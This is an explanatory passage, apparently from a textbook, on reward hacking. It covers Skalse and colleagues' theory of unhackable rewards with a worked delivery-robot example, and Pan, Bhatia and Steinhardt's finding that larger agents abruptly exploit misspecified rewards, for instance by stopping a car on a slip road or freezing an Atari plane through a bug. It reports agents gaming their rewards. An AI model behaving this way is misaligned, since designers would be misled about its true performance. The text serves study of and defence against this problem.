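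With a finite list of policies, a useful reward can be unhackable without being perfect. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never ranks two combinations in the wrong order, although it misses some differences. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different patterns of behaviour, there is a non-constant reward that never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies but doesn't match that ranking exactly.

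This changes once policies can choose at random. If neither the true reward nor another reward is constant, the other reward can be unhackable over the set of all such policies only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does. To see why, suppose the delivery robot's customer would score the pavement route 10, the 27-step detour 9 and the flower-bed route 0. The repaired reward, with its penalty of 0.5 per step on flowers, puts these routes in the same order. But consider a robot that takes the pavement four times out of five and the flower bed the fifth time.

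| Policy | Repaired reward | Customer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 7.9 | 10 |
| 80% pavement, 20% flower bed | 7.54 | 8 |
| Detour | 7.3 | 9 |
| Flower bed | 6.1 | 0 |

The repaired reward ranks the mixture above the detour, but the customer prefers the detour. Under the repaired reward, a mixture beats the detour if the robot tramples the flowers on fewer than a third of its trips. The customer's limit is a tenth, so the two rankings differ for every mixture between those limits. A penalty of exactly 1.55 per step on flowers would make the limits equal, and any other penalty would misrank some mixture relative to the detour. With more routes, the designer would have to match every such limit exactly.

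Considering only near-optimal policies does not solve the problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same result holds for any set of near-optimal policies with a margin above zero. In the example, a margin of 0.6 would include the pavement, the detour and the troublesome mixture.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, and a hackable reward doesn't always lead to reward hacking. Here the pavement is best under both rankings, so a robot that learns the optimal policy will behave well. The repair is still worthwhile, because the original reward ranked the flower bed first. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small losses of true value, or give more weight to policies that training is likely to produce.

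They also recommend validating the trained policy before deployment, which requires running it several times. A designer who watched the mixed robot make one delivery would have an 80% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but after ten deliveries that chance would fall to about 11%.

### Flaws that appear as agents improve

The policies that training is likely to find can change as agents become more capable. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provided early evidence of this, using networks that are tiny by current standards. They wrote nine faulty rewards for an Atari game and simulations of traffic, pandemic response and insulin dosing. They mainly varied network size, but also tried longer training, more precise actions and better observations. Five of the rewards led to a drop in the true reward, and in four cases the drop was abrupt.

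In one traffic task, the faulty reward measured average speed instead of average journey time. Smaller networks let a car join the motorway from a slip road, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the slip road, as in the traffic tests of Preference-Based Reward Repair. Average speed went up, but so did average journey time, because the stationary car's passengers never arrived. A designer who had inspected only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and had little warning of the change.

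Hacking can occur even when the faulty reward and the true one are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation in three of the four settings they checked, all except the motorway task, and hacking still occurred in some of those three.

More capable agents do not always earn less of the true reward. In the Atari game, the true reward was the game's score, but the faulty reward favored surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level and earned a high reward without flying.

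Pan and colleagues suggested comparing each new policy with a trusted one and flagging it if their actions differed too much. They tried several measures of difference and scored each by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one. Guessing would score 50%. One measure scored 88.9% on a traffic task but 45.2% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88.1% on the pandemic task but 57.1% on a different traffic task. Every measure they reported fell below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which to trust.

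It is safer to repeat the inspection whenever the agent becomes more capable, and to search for flaws with the strongest agent available, since the stronger model in Rajan's audit found suspect patches for far more tasks. If a team can afford to train a larger agent than the one it plans to deploy, the larger agent may reveal the next abrupt change before deployment.
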